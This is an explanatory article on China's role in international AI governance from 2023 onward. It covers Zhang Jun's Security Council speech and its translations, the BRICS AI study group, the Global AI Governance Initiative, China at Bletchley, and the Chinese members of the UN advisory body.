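# China in multilateral and US-China AI diplomacy during 2023

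## The situation in 2023 and China's statement to the UN Security Council

In 2023 China took part in several international discussions on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its ambassador spoke in July at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. In August President Xi Jinping announced an AI study group of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Two Chinese experts joined a UN advisory body in October. At the start of November China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain, and two weeks later Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. None of this produced binding rules, so the significance of each statement depends largely on its exact wording and on the authority of whoever made it.

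Interest in AI surged after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023), a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a heated discussion of the risks, including ChatGPT's effect on military operations.

The United States was meanwhile restricting China's access to AI hardware. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced export controls meant to limit China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that the controls took effect on 7 October for chipmaking equipment, 12 October for Americans' support of certain Chinese chip plants, and 21 October for advanced chips. On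 17 October 2023 the department tightened the rules. New thresholds covered the A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to sell in China under the 2022 limits, and exporters needed licences to ship to many more countries. The next day, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of its positions on AI governance.

Several Chinese bodies have a say in AI diplomacy. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the country at the UN. The Ministry of Science and Technology makes innovation policy and has an expert committee on AI governance. The Cyberspace Administration oversees online content, data security and privacy. It released interim rules for generative AI on 13 July 2023, five days before the Council met. *AI Safety in China #1* covers both the rules and the Council debate. Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance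 that describes itself as independent of any government.

China had also raised AI at the UN before. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, listed the occasions in his speech: an informal Council meeting on emerging technologies in 2021, two position papers (on military AI and on the ethics of AI), and the Global Security Initiative concept paper of February 2023, which proposed more exchanges on AI security and an international mechanism open to all countries. Zhang said China had hosted the 2021 meeting, and Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that China organised it with Kenya and Mexico.

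### The debate of 18 July 2023

The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the debate as part of a wider campaign that included an AI safety summit planned for the autumn. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the meeting. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by Jack Clark, co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who gave a personal view and warned of human extinction. All fifteen members then made statements, but the Council did not vote on anything.

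Zhang spoke as China's permanent representative, so his speech counts as an official position in a way that Zeng's does not. But he called his five principles preliminary observations, and a speech of this kind commits a government to very little.

The speech exists in three versions, which differ at a few important points. Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023) is the verbatim record in that language. UN translators produced the English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). China also published its own English text, archived as AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

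| Chinese record | Literal sense | UN English record | China's English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 脱缰的野马 | a wild horse that has slipped its reins | "running away from us like a wild horse" | "a runaway wild horse" |
| 摁下停止键 | press the stop key | "press the pause button" | "press the stop button" |
| 个别发达国家 | one or a few developed countries | "Certain developed countries" | "A certain developed country" |
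| 小院高墙 | small yard, high wall | "exclusive clubs" | "exclusive clubs" |

### Zhang Jun's five principles

Zhang's first principle was to put ethics first. He argued that the effects of AI might exceed human understanding, and that developers should therefore follow two basic rules, a "people-centred approach" and "AI for good". The speech's most vivid warning, the image of the wild horse, came under this principle. It is a stock Chinese image for anything out of control, and it means much the same if translated as "runaway horse", as in the news reports. Zhang's request under this principle was modest. He wanted countries to gradually build up ethical norms, laws and policies, with each remaining free to design a system that suits its own conditions.

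The second principle, safety and controllability, was the most concrete. Zhang called safety the bottom line and asked the international community to set up mechanisms for risk warning and response. He said that risks beyond human control and autonomous killing by machines must not occur. He wanted AI to be tested and evaluated across its whole life cycle, and he wanted people to be able to halt it at critical moments. He also said that leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for what and avoid developing or using technologies that may have serious negative consequences.

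Zhang was describing an emergency control for shutting off a system when something goes wrong, and he did not ask anyone to suspend development. The Chinese word means "stop", and China's own English text also uses "stop". The UN's English record uses the weaker "pause", which readers could take as an allusion to a March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.

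Zhang agreed with Clark that testing was needed, but he also proposed no body to run the tests or the warning mechanism. Clark had just told the Council that no standards existed for testing the most capable systems, and had named China's new generative AI rules among several policies that rely on testing. Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. Zhang replied that many of the Secretary-General's proposals deserved study, and supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN, a much weaker role than oversight.

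Zhang's third point was fairness. He said developing countries should have equal access to AI products and services, and more voice and decision-making power in the field. Without naming anyone, he then criticized what he described as efforts to seek technological hegemony, build exclusive small clubs and maliciously obstruct the technological development of others. The Chinese phrase for those responsible could mean one country or several. The UN translators chose the plural, but China's English text uses the singular, which leaves little doubt about the target.

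Zhang repeated the complaint under the fourth principle, openness. He accepted that technological progress has to be balanced against safe use, and said the best way to do that was open cooperation across disciplines, industries and borders. In Chinese, he then rejected the "small yard, high wall", the Chinese rendering of a Biden administration slogan. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described US technology restrictions as a high fence around a small yard. Both English versions translate the phrase as "exclusive clubs", which loses the allusion to the US slogan.

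Zhang's fifth principle was peaceful use. He suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts and how the UN could use it for peace. He also asked all countries to keep to a responsible defence policy, not to use AI to seek military hegemony or undermine other states' territorial integrity, and to avoid the misuse of AI weapons. These requests would still allow countries to build such weapons. Guterres had called for a binding ban, by 2026, on autonomous weapons that work without human control, and had urged that human control over nuclear weapons never be withdrawn. Zhang took up neither request, although his second principle opposed machines that kill on their own.

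### The American statement and the quarrel over the forum

The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke directly after Zhang. He did not mention export controls or answer the charge of hegemony. He made his own criticism, also without naming anyone, when he said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". For military AI, he promoted a political declaration drafted by the United States that required such systems to be accountable to a human chain of command, a position close to Zhang's.

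The two grievances are connected. When the United States introduced the chip controls in October 2022, Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, said that China was using its computing capabilities to surveil its own citizens and modernise its military, DIGITIMES reported. In the American account, the controls that Zhang presented as malicious obstruction were partly a response to the repression DeLaurentis warned about. Neither man tried to persuade the other of this in the chamber, where the format of set speeches gave them little opportunity.

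Other members disputed whether the Council should be discussing AI. Brazil thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a matter of peace and security, and considered the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, the best forum for a long-term discussion. Ghana thanked Britain for the meeting and objected only to the Council writing principles on its own.

Russia objected most strongly. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us" and that Britain's concept note contained no concrete argument for a link between AI and international security. He had put the question to an AI system and took its answer as support for his position, although it listed three threats (cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation). Russia also opposed any supranational oversight body for AI.

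China did not join the objections to the Council discussing AI. Zhang welcomed the British chair, claimed credit for China having brought emerging technologies to the Council in 2021, and proposed a topic for the Council to study. As a permanent member, China has an obvious interest in using a forum where it holds a veto. But Zhang also called for the full participation of all countries, especially developing ones, a position close to that of Brazil and Ghana.

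### Did the speech show concern about extreme risks?

News organisations emphasised different parts of the speech. Reuters led with the runaway horse metaphor and set it beside the American warning about repression. Chinese state media gave the metaphor less emphasis. *China backs UN to build guiding principles for AI* (2023), from the broadcaster CGTN, opened with the UN's coordinating role, and Global Times used one of Xi's foreign policy slogans in its headline, *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future* (2023).

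Concordia AI thought Zhang's references to human control suggest that the Chinese government is aware of extreme AI risks and concerned about them. It added that whether China or any other government will be willing to act on such risks "remains to be seen".

There is some evidence that Zhang was concerned about humans losing control of AI, and not only about weapons or misuse. He named risks beyond human control and autonomous killing by machines in two separate clauses, so the first cannot just mean weapons. He also asked companies to refrain from developing certain technologies. If he had been concerned only about misuse, he would have addressed only how people use them. The idea was already circulating in China. On 26 May Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public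 statement of this kind by the head of a major Chinese technology company.

But Zhang's language was also very general. The specific dangers he listed were breaches of privacy, false information, inequality, disrupted employment and misuse by terrorists. He never mentioned extinction or catastrophe, though Guterres and Zeng had both raised the prospect within the hour. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister was much more explicit, saying that some models had shown capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and proposing a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Since Mozambique sounded more alarmed than China, Zhang's speech is weak evidence of unusual alarm in Beijing.

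The Chinese phrase translated as "safety and controllability", 安全可控, is also ambiguous. 安全 means both safety and security, and Chinese technology policy had for years used the whole phrase for equipment that the state can trust and that does not leave it dependent on foreign suppliers. An official who calls for controllable AI may mean the state's control over companies and information as much as people's control over machines. That month's domestic rules support this reading, because they did not address extreme risks such as losing control of advanced systems, as Concordia AI itself observed.

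The speech is decent evidence that by mid-2023 Chinese diplomats considered loss of control a proper subject for an official statement, but weak evidence of how much the government worried about it. Zhang was far more pointed about access to technology and exclusion from it, the main subjects of two of the five principles.

### The same themes in 2025 and 2026

On 24 September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, addressed another Council meeting on AI, held under South Korea's presidency. The machine transcript published by the United Nations is based on the interpretation and is not an official record, but it clearly shows continuity with China's 2023 statement. Ma wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. He rejected decoupling and high fences around a small yard, a metaphor that the interpreter kept but the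 2023 translators did not. He also warned of an arms race that might lead to disasters. None of his four points repeated China's earlier call for life-cycle testing or a stop button.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* drew a more cautious conclusion from Ma's remarks than from Zhang's. It described Ma's remarks as expressing concern about autonomous weapons, arms races and terrorist misuse, and did not mention extreme risks in general. Yet Ma's sentence on human control was, if anything, plainer than Zhang's. The English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), reduces that sentence to a bottom line of "security and controllability".

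The American position had changed more. In 2023 DeLaurentis had welcomed further Council discussions on managing AI, but in 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over it.

By then the General Assembly had become the main UN venue, much as Brazil had wanted. Ma welcomed its decision to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. He also pointed to a China-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity, which the Assembly had adopted by consensus. Zhang's third principle had therefore led to a UN text within about a year. Ma did not list the risk-warning mechanism that Zhang had asked for under his second principle among the achievements.

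Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, took the same position in 2026. In September he asked the Council to give equal weight to development and security, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. At a debate on 24 November he went a little further than Zhang had. He wanted AI to stay under human control at all times and spoke of risks inherent in AI as well as those that derive from it, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). Xinhua's shorter English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), omits both points but keeps the complaint about technological barriers.

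## The BRICS AI study group and the Global AI Governance Initiative

### Xi's announcement in Johannesburg

Five weeks after the Security Council debate, Xi Jinping raised AI himself at the BRICS summit in South Africa. On 23 August, Xi (2023), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, told the other leaders that their countries had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date" within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. He gave no start date, membership or budget.

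Xi then said the BRICS countries needed to let the group play its full role, expand cooperation on AI, and step up information exchange and technological cooperation. He said they also needed to fend off risks together and develop governance frameworks and standards with broad support, so that AI became "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". Most of these are jobs for the five governments, and only the first directly concerns the study group, so the speech is weak evidence that anyone meant the group to write standards. Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS countries agree to launch AI study group* (2023) overstated the result by reporting that the countries had also agreed to develop governance frameworks, when Xi had said only that they needed to.

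The summit summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) leaves out the study group. It includes a call to help establish "an international mechanism with wide participation", which is not in the published speech. The ministry did not explain the difference, but Chinese officials returned to the idea of a wider mechanism that autumn.

The institute is a telecommunications body, with a council and national branches, that promotes practical cooperation on information and communications technology. Moyo (2023), in *BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence*, dates its founding to 2016, but published dates conflict, possibly in part because members have joined in stages and some had still not nominated a branch in 2024.

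The plan for an AI group was older than Xi's speech. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, traces it to the declarations of the sixth and seventh meetings of BRICS communications ministers. These meetings are annual and the tenth took place in 2024, which puts the two declarations in 2020 and 2021. Xi was therefore endorsing, as head of state, a plan that officials had put in writing about two years earlier.

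### What became of the study group

The AI study group started slowly. Thirteen months after the speech, the BRICS communications ministers met at Innopolis in Russia. Their declaration, BRICS (2024), recalls the decision to create four study groups, covering AI, next-generation communications, the internet in industry and electromagnetic radiation. The groups still had only draft terms of reference, and the ministers encouraged them "to start work immediately".

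By June 2025 the institute's council had adopted the terms of reference and members had nominated chairs and vice-chairs, according to the declaration of the next ministers' meeting, BRICS (2025). In August 2026 the council met in Pune, India, and reviewed updates from the study groups, including the one on AI, according to Outlook Business' *AI digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune* (2026), which gives no details of the updates.

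Little about the BRICS AI study group is public. It reports to the council, but does not appear to have published any study or standard in the three years after Xi announced it. Jiang says it covers key technologies, algorithms, standards and applications, and mentions joint research without naming any results. The institute's Chinese branch has been more visible. It organised a workshop at a UN-backed AI summit in 2025, according to AI for Good's *Global AI convergence in action* (2025).

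On 19 July 2024 China launched a separate body of its own, the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, in Beijing, with ambassadors from several BRICS countries attending. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, carries out the centre's work. At the launch Shan Zhongde, a vice minister, suggested that the centre cooperate on research, industry, standards and a "BRICS plan" for AI governance. Within three weeks the centre was asking companies and universities to submit examples of cooperation.

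The centre's later output has been mostly commercial. In January 2025 it opened a platform for matching businesses, transferring technology and training staff. That July it formed a committee of enterprises and released a framework to guide AI companies expanding abroad, which China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) called its first key outcome. At Innopolis, BRICS ministers said they "note" the Chinese initiative and its invitation to join, which in diplomatic language is well short of endorsing it. They used the same words for a Russian plan for an AI alliance.

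### Why the members find it hard to cooperate

Jiang and his team want BRICS cooperation to succeed, which makes the obstacles described in their Fudan report useful evidence. They begin with the gap in capability between members. China filed 61.1% of the world's AI patents in 2022, while the other members' shares were small. Only about 55% of Ethiopians had electricity that year. By the time of the report, BRICS had grown to eleven members after expansions in 2024 and 2025, and the team expected greater diversity to make coordination harder.

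Members also depend on Western technology to very different degrees, which makes it difficult to buy equipment jointly or share computing power. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rely on it heavily and try to limit the risk, whereas sanctions have pushed Russia and Iran towards making their own. BRICS governments that want American chips may also have to give up Chinese ones. The report's best example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, for which the Biden administration required G42 to get rid of equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

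Some of the distrust is directed at China. Jiang writes that India stays wary of dominant technological powers "from either East or West", and the Eastern power is presumably China. The members also regulate data differently and have no common equivalent to the European Union's data protection law. The report also blames Western "suppression", but most of the obstacles it lists would remain without export controls.

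BRICS has found it easier to agree on statements. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders adopted a separate text on AI, which they singled out as significant in their main declaration, BRICS (2025). In it they called for global governance that meets the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", respects sovereignty and operates under national rules and the UN Charter. Their foreign ministers repeated the call for inclusive governance under the UN that September, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). In New Delhi in May 2026, the ministers focused on growth and access to AI resources, according to TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement*.

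Some of the language in these texts is close to China's. At Innopolis, the BRICS communications ministers affirmed the right of all countries to develop and use AI on an equal basis. This right is a central point of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced eight weeks after the Johannesburg summit.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, at the opening of a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many of the governments it was aimed at attended. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, which summarises and quotes the official text, called it the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance. The Initiative also carried more authority than Zhang Jun's speech in July.

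The two overlap a good deal, though they also differ. Both call for a people-centred approach, "AI for good" and a greater voice for developing countries.

| Subject | Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Risks beyond human control must not occur; people must be able to halt AI at critical moments | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and make it easier to explain |
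| Testing | Testing across the whole life cycle | A testing and assessment system based on levels of risk |
| Access | Equal access to AI products and services | Equal rights to develop and use AI |
| Sovereignty | No use of AI to undermine other states' territorial integrity | Respect for other countries' national sovereignty in AI |
| Terrorism | One of several dangers listed | Joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and international organised crime |
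| Role of the UN | A central coordinating role | Discussions within the UN on establishing an international institution to govern AI |

The biggest change, shown in the last row, is that China supported discussions to set up an institution three months after Zhang's speech, although this support commits it to very little. Concordia AI found it unclear what kind of institution China had in mind, but expected it to push for developing countries to have a strong presence.

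A less obvious change was from equal access to AI products, which makes developing countries customers, to an equal right to develop AI. That right gives them, and China, grounds to object when another state withholds the chips they need. The United States had tightened its restrictions on those chips the day before.

On safety, the Initiative is more practical than the speech in that it calls for testing by level of risk. This lets a regulator concentrate on the most dangerous systems, whereas life-cycle testing alone sets no priorities. The passage on terrorism also calls for governments to act together, and Concordia AI thought it might mean that China was interested in sharing information internationally about how terrorists could use AI. The Initiative also covers privacy, bias and the ethical review of research.

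China followed up the Initiative with two documents in September 2024. A national standards committee issued the first, a domestic safety framework, as part of implementing the Initiative. The framework lists the risks that AI could become uncontrollable or be misused for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Concordia AI found that its technical measures mostly did not address these. At the UN, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the second, a plan to help developing countries with AI research, applications and training. It also supported joint risk assessments. China called it a plan "for Good and for All", and by 2025 BRICS ministers were using the same phrase in their texts.

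### China at Bletchley Park

China first presented the Initiative to a largely Western audience two weeks after its launch, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited it in his speech at the opening plenary. He called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control, and for more representation of developing countries, according to Concordia AI. He also said that China was willing to contribute to "an international mechanism with broad participation", nearly the same words that the Foreign Ministry had added to its summary of Xi's speech in August.

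China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and to continue a global dialogue. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended, as did Alibaba and Tencent. The head of Concordia AI also attended, so Concordia AI had a stake in the event it was describing. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said afterwards that he was pleased China had signed the same text as everyone else, and called it "a good start".

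China's participation at Bletchley suggests that it was willing to discuss AI governance in forums where neither it nor the developing world had a majority. Britain had chosen the guests and the subject, and the declaration dealt with frontier safety, which was not the first priority of the BRICS speech or most of the Initiative. But China gave up nothing by signing the nonbinding declaration, and Wu used the summit to promote the Initiative.

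The Fudan team was later more critical of the Bletchley summit. Jiang counts it among the summits that developed countries used to advance agendas suited to their own demands, leaving many developing countries to accept the resulting norms. The report does not dwell on China's part in approving the first of these norms.

### Inclusion or influence?

The case for taking China's language about inclusion at face value rests on what American and European discussions of AI governance leave out. Jiang argues that they rarely touch on building digital capacity or on technology assistance across borders, although these matter most to countries without an AI industry. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, writes in its *Forum* that China's offers to protect developing countries from exclusion probably carry more weight in places with no frontier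 AI company, which "covers most of the world". But she doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences, and gives Taiwan's efforts to build its own language model as a test case.

In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes China's newest AI organisation as a bid to compete with the United States on global AI governance and a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese technology. World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* describes BRICS's AI plans as part of a long effort to challenge Western domination of technology, and recalls that earlier ideas, such as an undersea cable bypassing the United States and Europe, came to nothing.

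The two readings can both be true, because a country can want poorer states to have more say and expect to benefit when they do. Xi complained in Johannesburg about exclusive groups "packaging their own rules as international norms", and Jiang openly lists greater global influence among the reasons for BRICS to cooperate. Events after 2023 somewhat favour the influence reading, because the centre that China controls was active while the group shared by all members still had no terms of reference. Some of that difference comes from the need for consensus, since one government can open an office much faster than eleven can agree on its purpose.

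China's interest in a new international institution eventually led to the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai and established at the same time as the World AI Conference there in July 2026. Xi gave the conference's keynote address, his first in person at the event. He called for AI laws, risk monitoring systems and emergency responses, and explicitly mentioned loss of control. Writing in DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as his first known reference to that risk specifically in AI. She was not sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, since "control" is as ambiguous in Chinese policy generally as it was in Zhang's speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noted the prominence Xi gave to AI's risks and the need for early warning, and attributed the shift partly to Chinese models nearing the frontier. Schaefer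 thought the new organization's offer was more attractive than those of most technology bodies China had previously tried to found, but said she would not be convinced that it was gaining traction until a broader range of countries had joined.

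## Chinese experts at the United Nations: Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan

Zeng Yi, a computer scientist, and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar, were the two members of the UN advisory body from Chinese institutions. They formally spoke only for themselves, unlike Zhang Jun, Xi Jinping and Wu Zhaohui, who spoke for the Chinese state in 2023. But Zeng and Zhang Linghan also sat on expert committees of Chinese ministries, so it is hard to know how far the views they expressed were their own.

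### The UN advisory body

Secretary-General António Guterres launched the body on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. He chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Governments could nominate candidates, and anyone else could do so through a public call, the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which closed on 31 August and allowed experts to nominate themselves.

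The UN biographies of Zeng and Zhang Linghan do not mention who nominated them. In a letter archived as Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), civil society groups had already complained about the timetable and the lack of information on how the UN would select members. It is therefore hard to tell how much government backing counted.

Members served in a personal capacity, but some were government officials. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and Singapore's chief AI officer, as well as executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

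Guterres wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023 on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways AI could speed up development, according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A second report was due by 31 August 2024, in time for a UN summit that September, and could include detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency. The body could only advise, and Henshall (2023) pointed out in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that it would have little power itself, though its recommendations might shape a future agency.

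### Zeng Yi's briefing to the Security Council

Zeng studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He joined the Ministry of Science and Technology's committee on AI governance in 2019 and has advised UNESCO, the World Health Organization and an ethics institute at Oxford, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. Concordia AI reported that the ministry's committee had seven experts. In May 2023 Zeng signed a statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

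Two months later he offered the Security Council his "personal view" of AI, according to the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

Zeng argued that chatbots and other current AI systems process information and seem intelligent, but have no real understanding, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents. He concluded that AI should not make life-and-death decisions, and that governments should not use it to automate negotiations with each other because it might exploit and amplify human deception and distrust. He also objected to chatbots using phrases such as "I think", since there is no "I" in the model. The Swiss representative later quoted his demand that AI never pretend to be human.

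He then said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. Zeng considered AI's lack of understanding part of the danger, because a system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life or death are. He said nobody had yet found a way to protect people from this. He did not explain why the result would be extinction rather than a lesser harm, which is a large gap in the argument.

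Zeng's long-term argument was more conventional. He argued that people have given superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) no practical reason to protect them, and that a solution might take decades. His research suggested that humans may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

Zeng also proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He thought experts would find it easier to agree on scientific and technical points, and could then help Council members with their decisions.

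| Subject | Zeng Yi | Zhang Jun, for China |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI | Has no real understanding; must not replace human decisions | At an early stage; its effects may exceed human understanding |
| Extinction | A risk from near-term and long-term AI | Not mentioned |
| AI in weapons | Effective human control of all such weapons, and no proliferation | No autonomous killing, and no misuse of AI weapons |
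| Nuclear weapons | Humans must always make the final decision | Not mentioned |
| Security Council | Should consider an expert working group | Could study AI's effects in conflicts |
| Role of the UN | A central role in setting up a framework | A central coordinating role |
| Barriers to technology | Not mentioned | Strong criticism, aimed at the United States |

Zhang Jun, who spoke later in the meeting, thanked both briefers but did not discuss the points that only Zeng had made. Zhang's and Zeng's positions were closest on human control and the role of the UN.

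Concordia AI concluded that Zeng's speech showed worries about long-term, catastrophic risks "within elite Chinese circles". This seems right if the phrase means scientists with access to officials, but the speech is not evidence that those officials agreed with him.

### Zhang Linghan's views

Zhang Linghan is a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing who writes about cyberspace law and the regulation of algorithms. According to her UN biography, she also sits on an expert committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Two weeks after joining the advisory body, she gave an interview to the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published as *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023).

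She called the Bletchley Declaration an important step in global AI governance and read it as proposing international mechanisms for safety cooperation, research, supervision and education. This reading overstated the declaration, because the signatories had not agreed to supervise anyone. She also thought the declaration reflected principles in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, including a human-centred approach and sovereign equality.

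Zhang Linghan was milder than the ambassador about American export controls. She said they might slow Chinese AI research for a while, because the United States dominated advanced graphics chips, but would eventually make China develop its own technology faster. She also saw room for cooperation. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, and she noted that both countries wanted watermarks on AI-generated content and required companies to assess systems in advance.

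The newspaper asked Zhang about a remark in *Time* magazine that people in China express concern about advanced AI less often than people in the West. She replied that China was still a follower in the AI industry, which made the Western concern easier to understand, but that Chinese law had always focused on security. The risks she described in detail were much more ordinary than those Zeng raised. She said that developers of Chinese chatbots have to screen out ambiguous or sarcastic content and abusive slang, and that models that work mainly in English may mistranslate what users mean.

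She thought it was too early to say what kind of international regulator was possible, but she expected mechanisms within the UN to have the best chance of winning consensus.

Zhang Linghan was a lead author of a proposed AI law for China, which a group of legal scholars published in March 2024 as an unofficial suggestion to legislators. A different group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had released a draft in August 2023, after the government put an AI law on its legislative plan. Concordia AI noted that the academy's draft required permits for the riskiest AI, and that safeguards against loss of control were one condition for getting a permit.

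### The advisory body's reports

The UN AI Advisory Body released its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the body's launch. According to the press release (UN AI Advisory Body 2023), the report proposed five principles for new institutions, among them that these institutions should include the global South and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also listed seven needed functions, ranging from regular assessments of AI to emergency response and binding rules on accountability, but left open who would perform them. The body asked for comments until the end of March.

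The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities and risks
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network of centres to train people and share computing power
- a global fund for countries that lack computing power and data
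- common principles for AI training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The body decided against recommending an international AI agency. Its consultations had persuaded it that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It named developments that might change this, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and signs of superintelligence. Zeng had wanted governments to start working on such dangers at once. The body acknowledged that some people it consulted feared extinction, but chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks.

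No public evidence shows what Zeng or Zhang Linghan contributed. The final report lists them as members, but it is a collective text representing a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full. The UN technology envoy's office visited China from 9 to 12 April 2024 as part of the consultations, but the published list of meetings names no participants. Of the 348 respondents to a survey of experts on AI risks, 14 were from China and 72 were from the United States.

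Some of the recommendations suited Beijing, particularly the fund and the training network. The body also complained that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. But when he launched the body, Guterres had called for developing countries to have access to AI, so this overlap does not show that its Chinese members were influential. The final report also gave human rights more prominence than Zhang Jun's five principles did.

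### How independent were the two experts?

There are good reasons to doubt that either was fully independent. Both worked for state institutions and advised ministries while they advised the UN. Zhang Linghan stayed close to the official line in her interview, especially on the Initiative and the UN. The Global Times reported that she felt "incredibly honored to represent China", although members serve in a personal capacity and are not supposed to represent their countries. However, that phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase and may reflect its view of her position more than her own.

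Zeng is the better example of independence, since his briefing went well beyond his ambassador's speech. Zhang Linghan also showed some independence by describing China as a follower in AI, whereas officials more often stress its strengths.

A scientist can go further than his government without opposing it. Zeng did not criticise any Chinese policy, and neither expert discussed the surveillance and censorship that the United States had alluded to in the Council. A government may also benefit when a respected scientist raises an idea its diplomats are not ready to adopt, because it can support the idea later or ignore it.

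Zeng and Zhang seem best described as trusted advisers with views of their own. Zeng's warning about extinction is good evidence of what he believed, and shows that a government adviser could say it abroad. Zhang's support for the UN is much weaker evidence of her views, because she would probably have expressed it whether or not she believed it. Their government ties were not unusual on the advisory body, where the Emirati minister was far closer to his government than either of them was to China's.

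### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Global Digital Compact that governments adopted in September 2024 included two of the seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. The General Assembly established both by consensus on 26 August 2025.

That consensus had ended by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. China backed the panel and urged it to make capacity-building a core issue.

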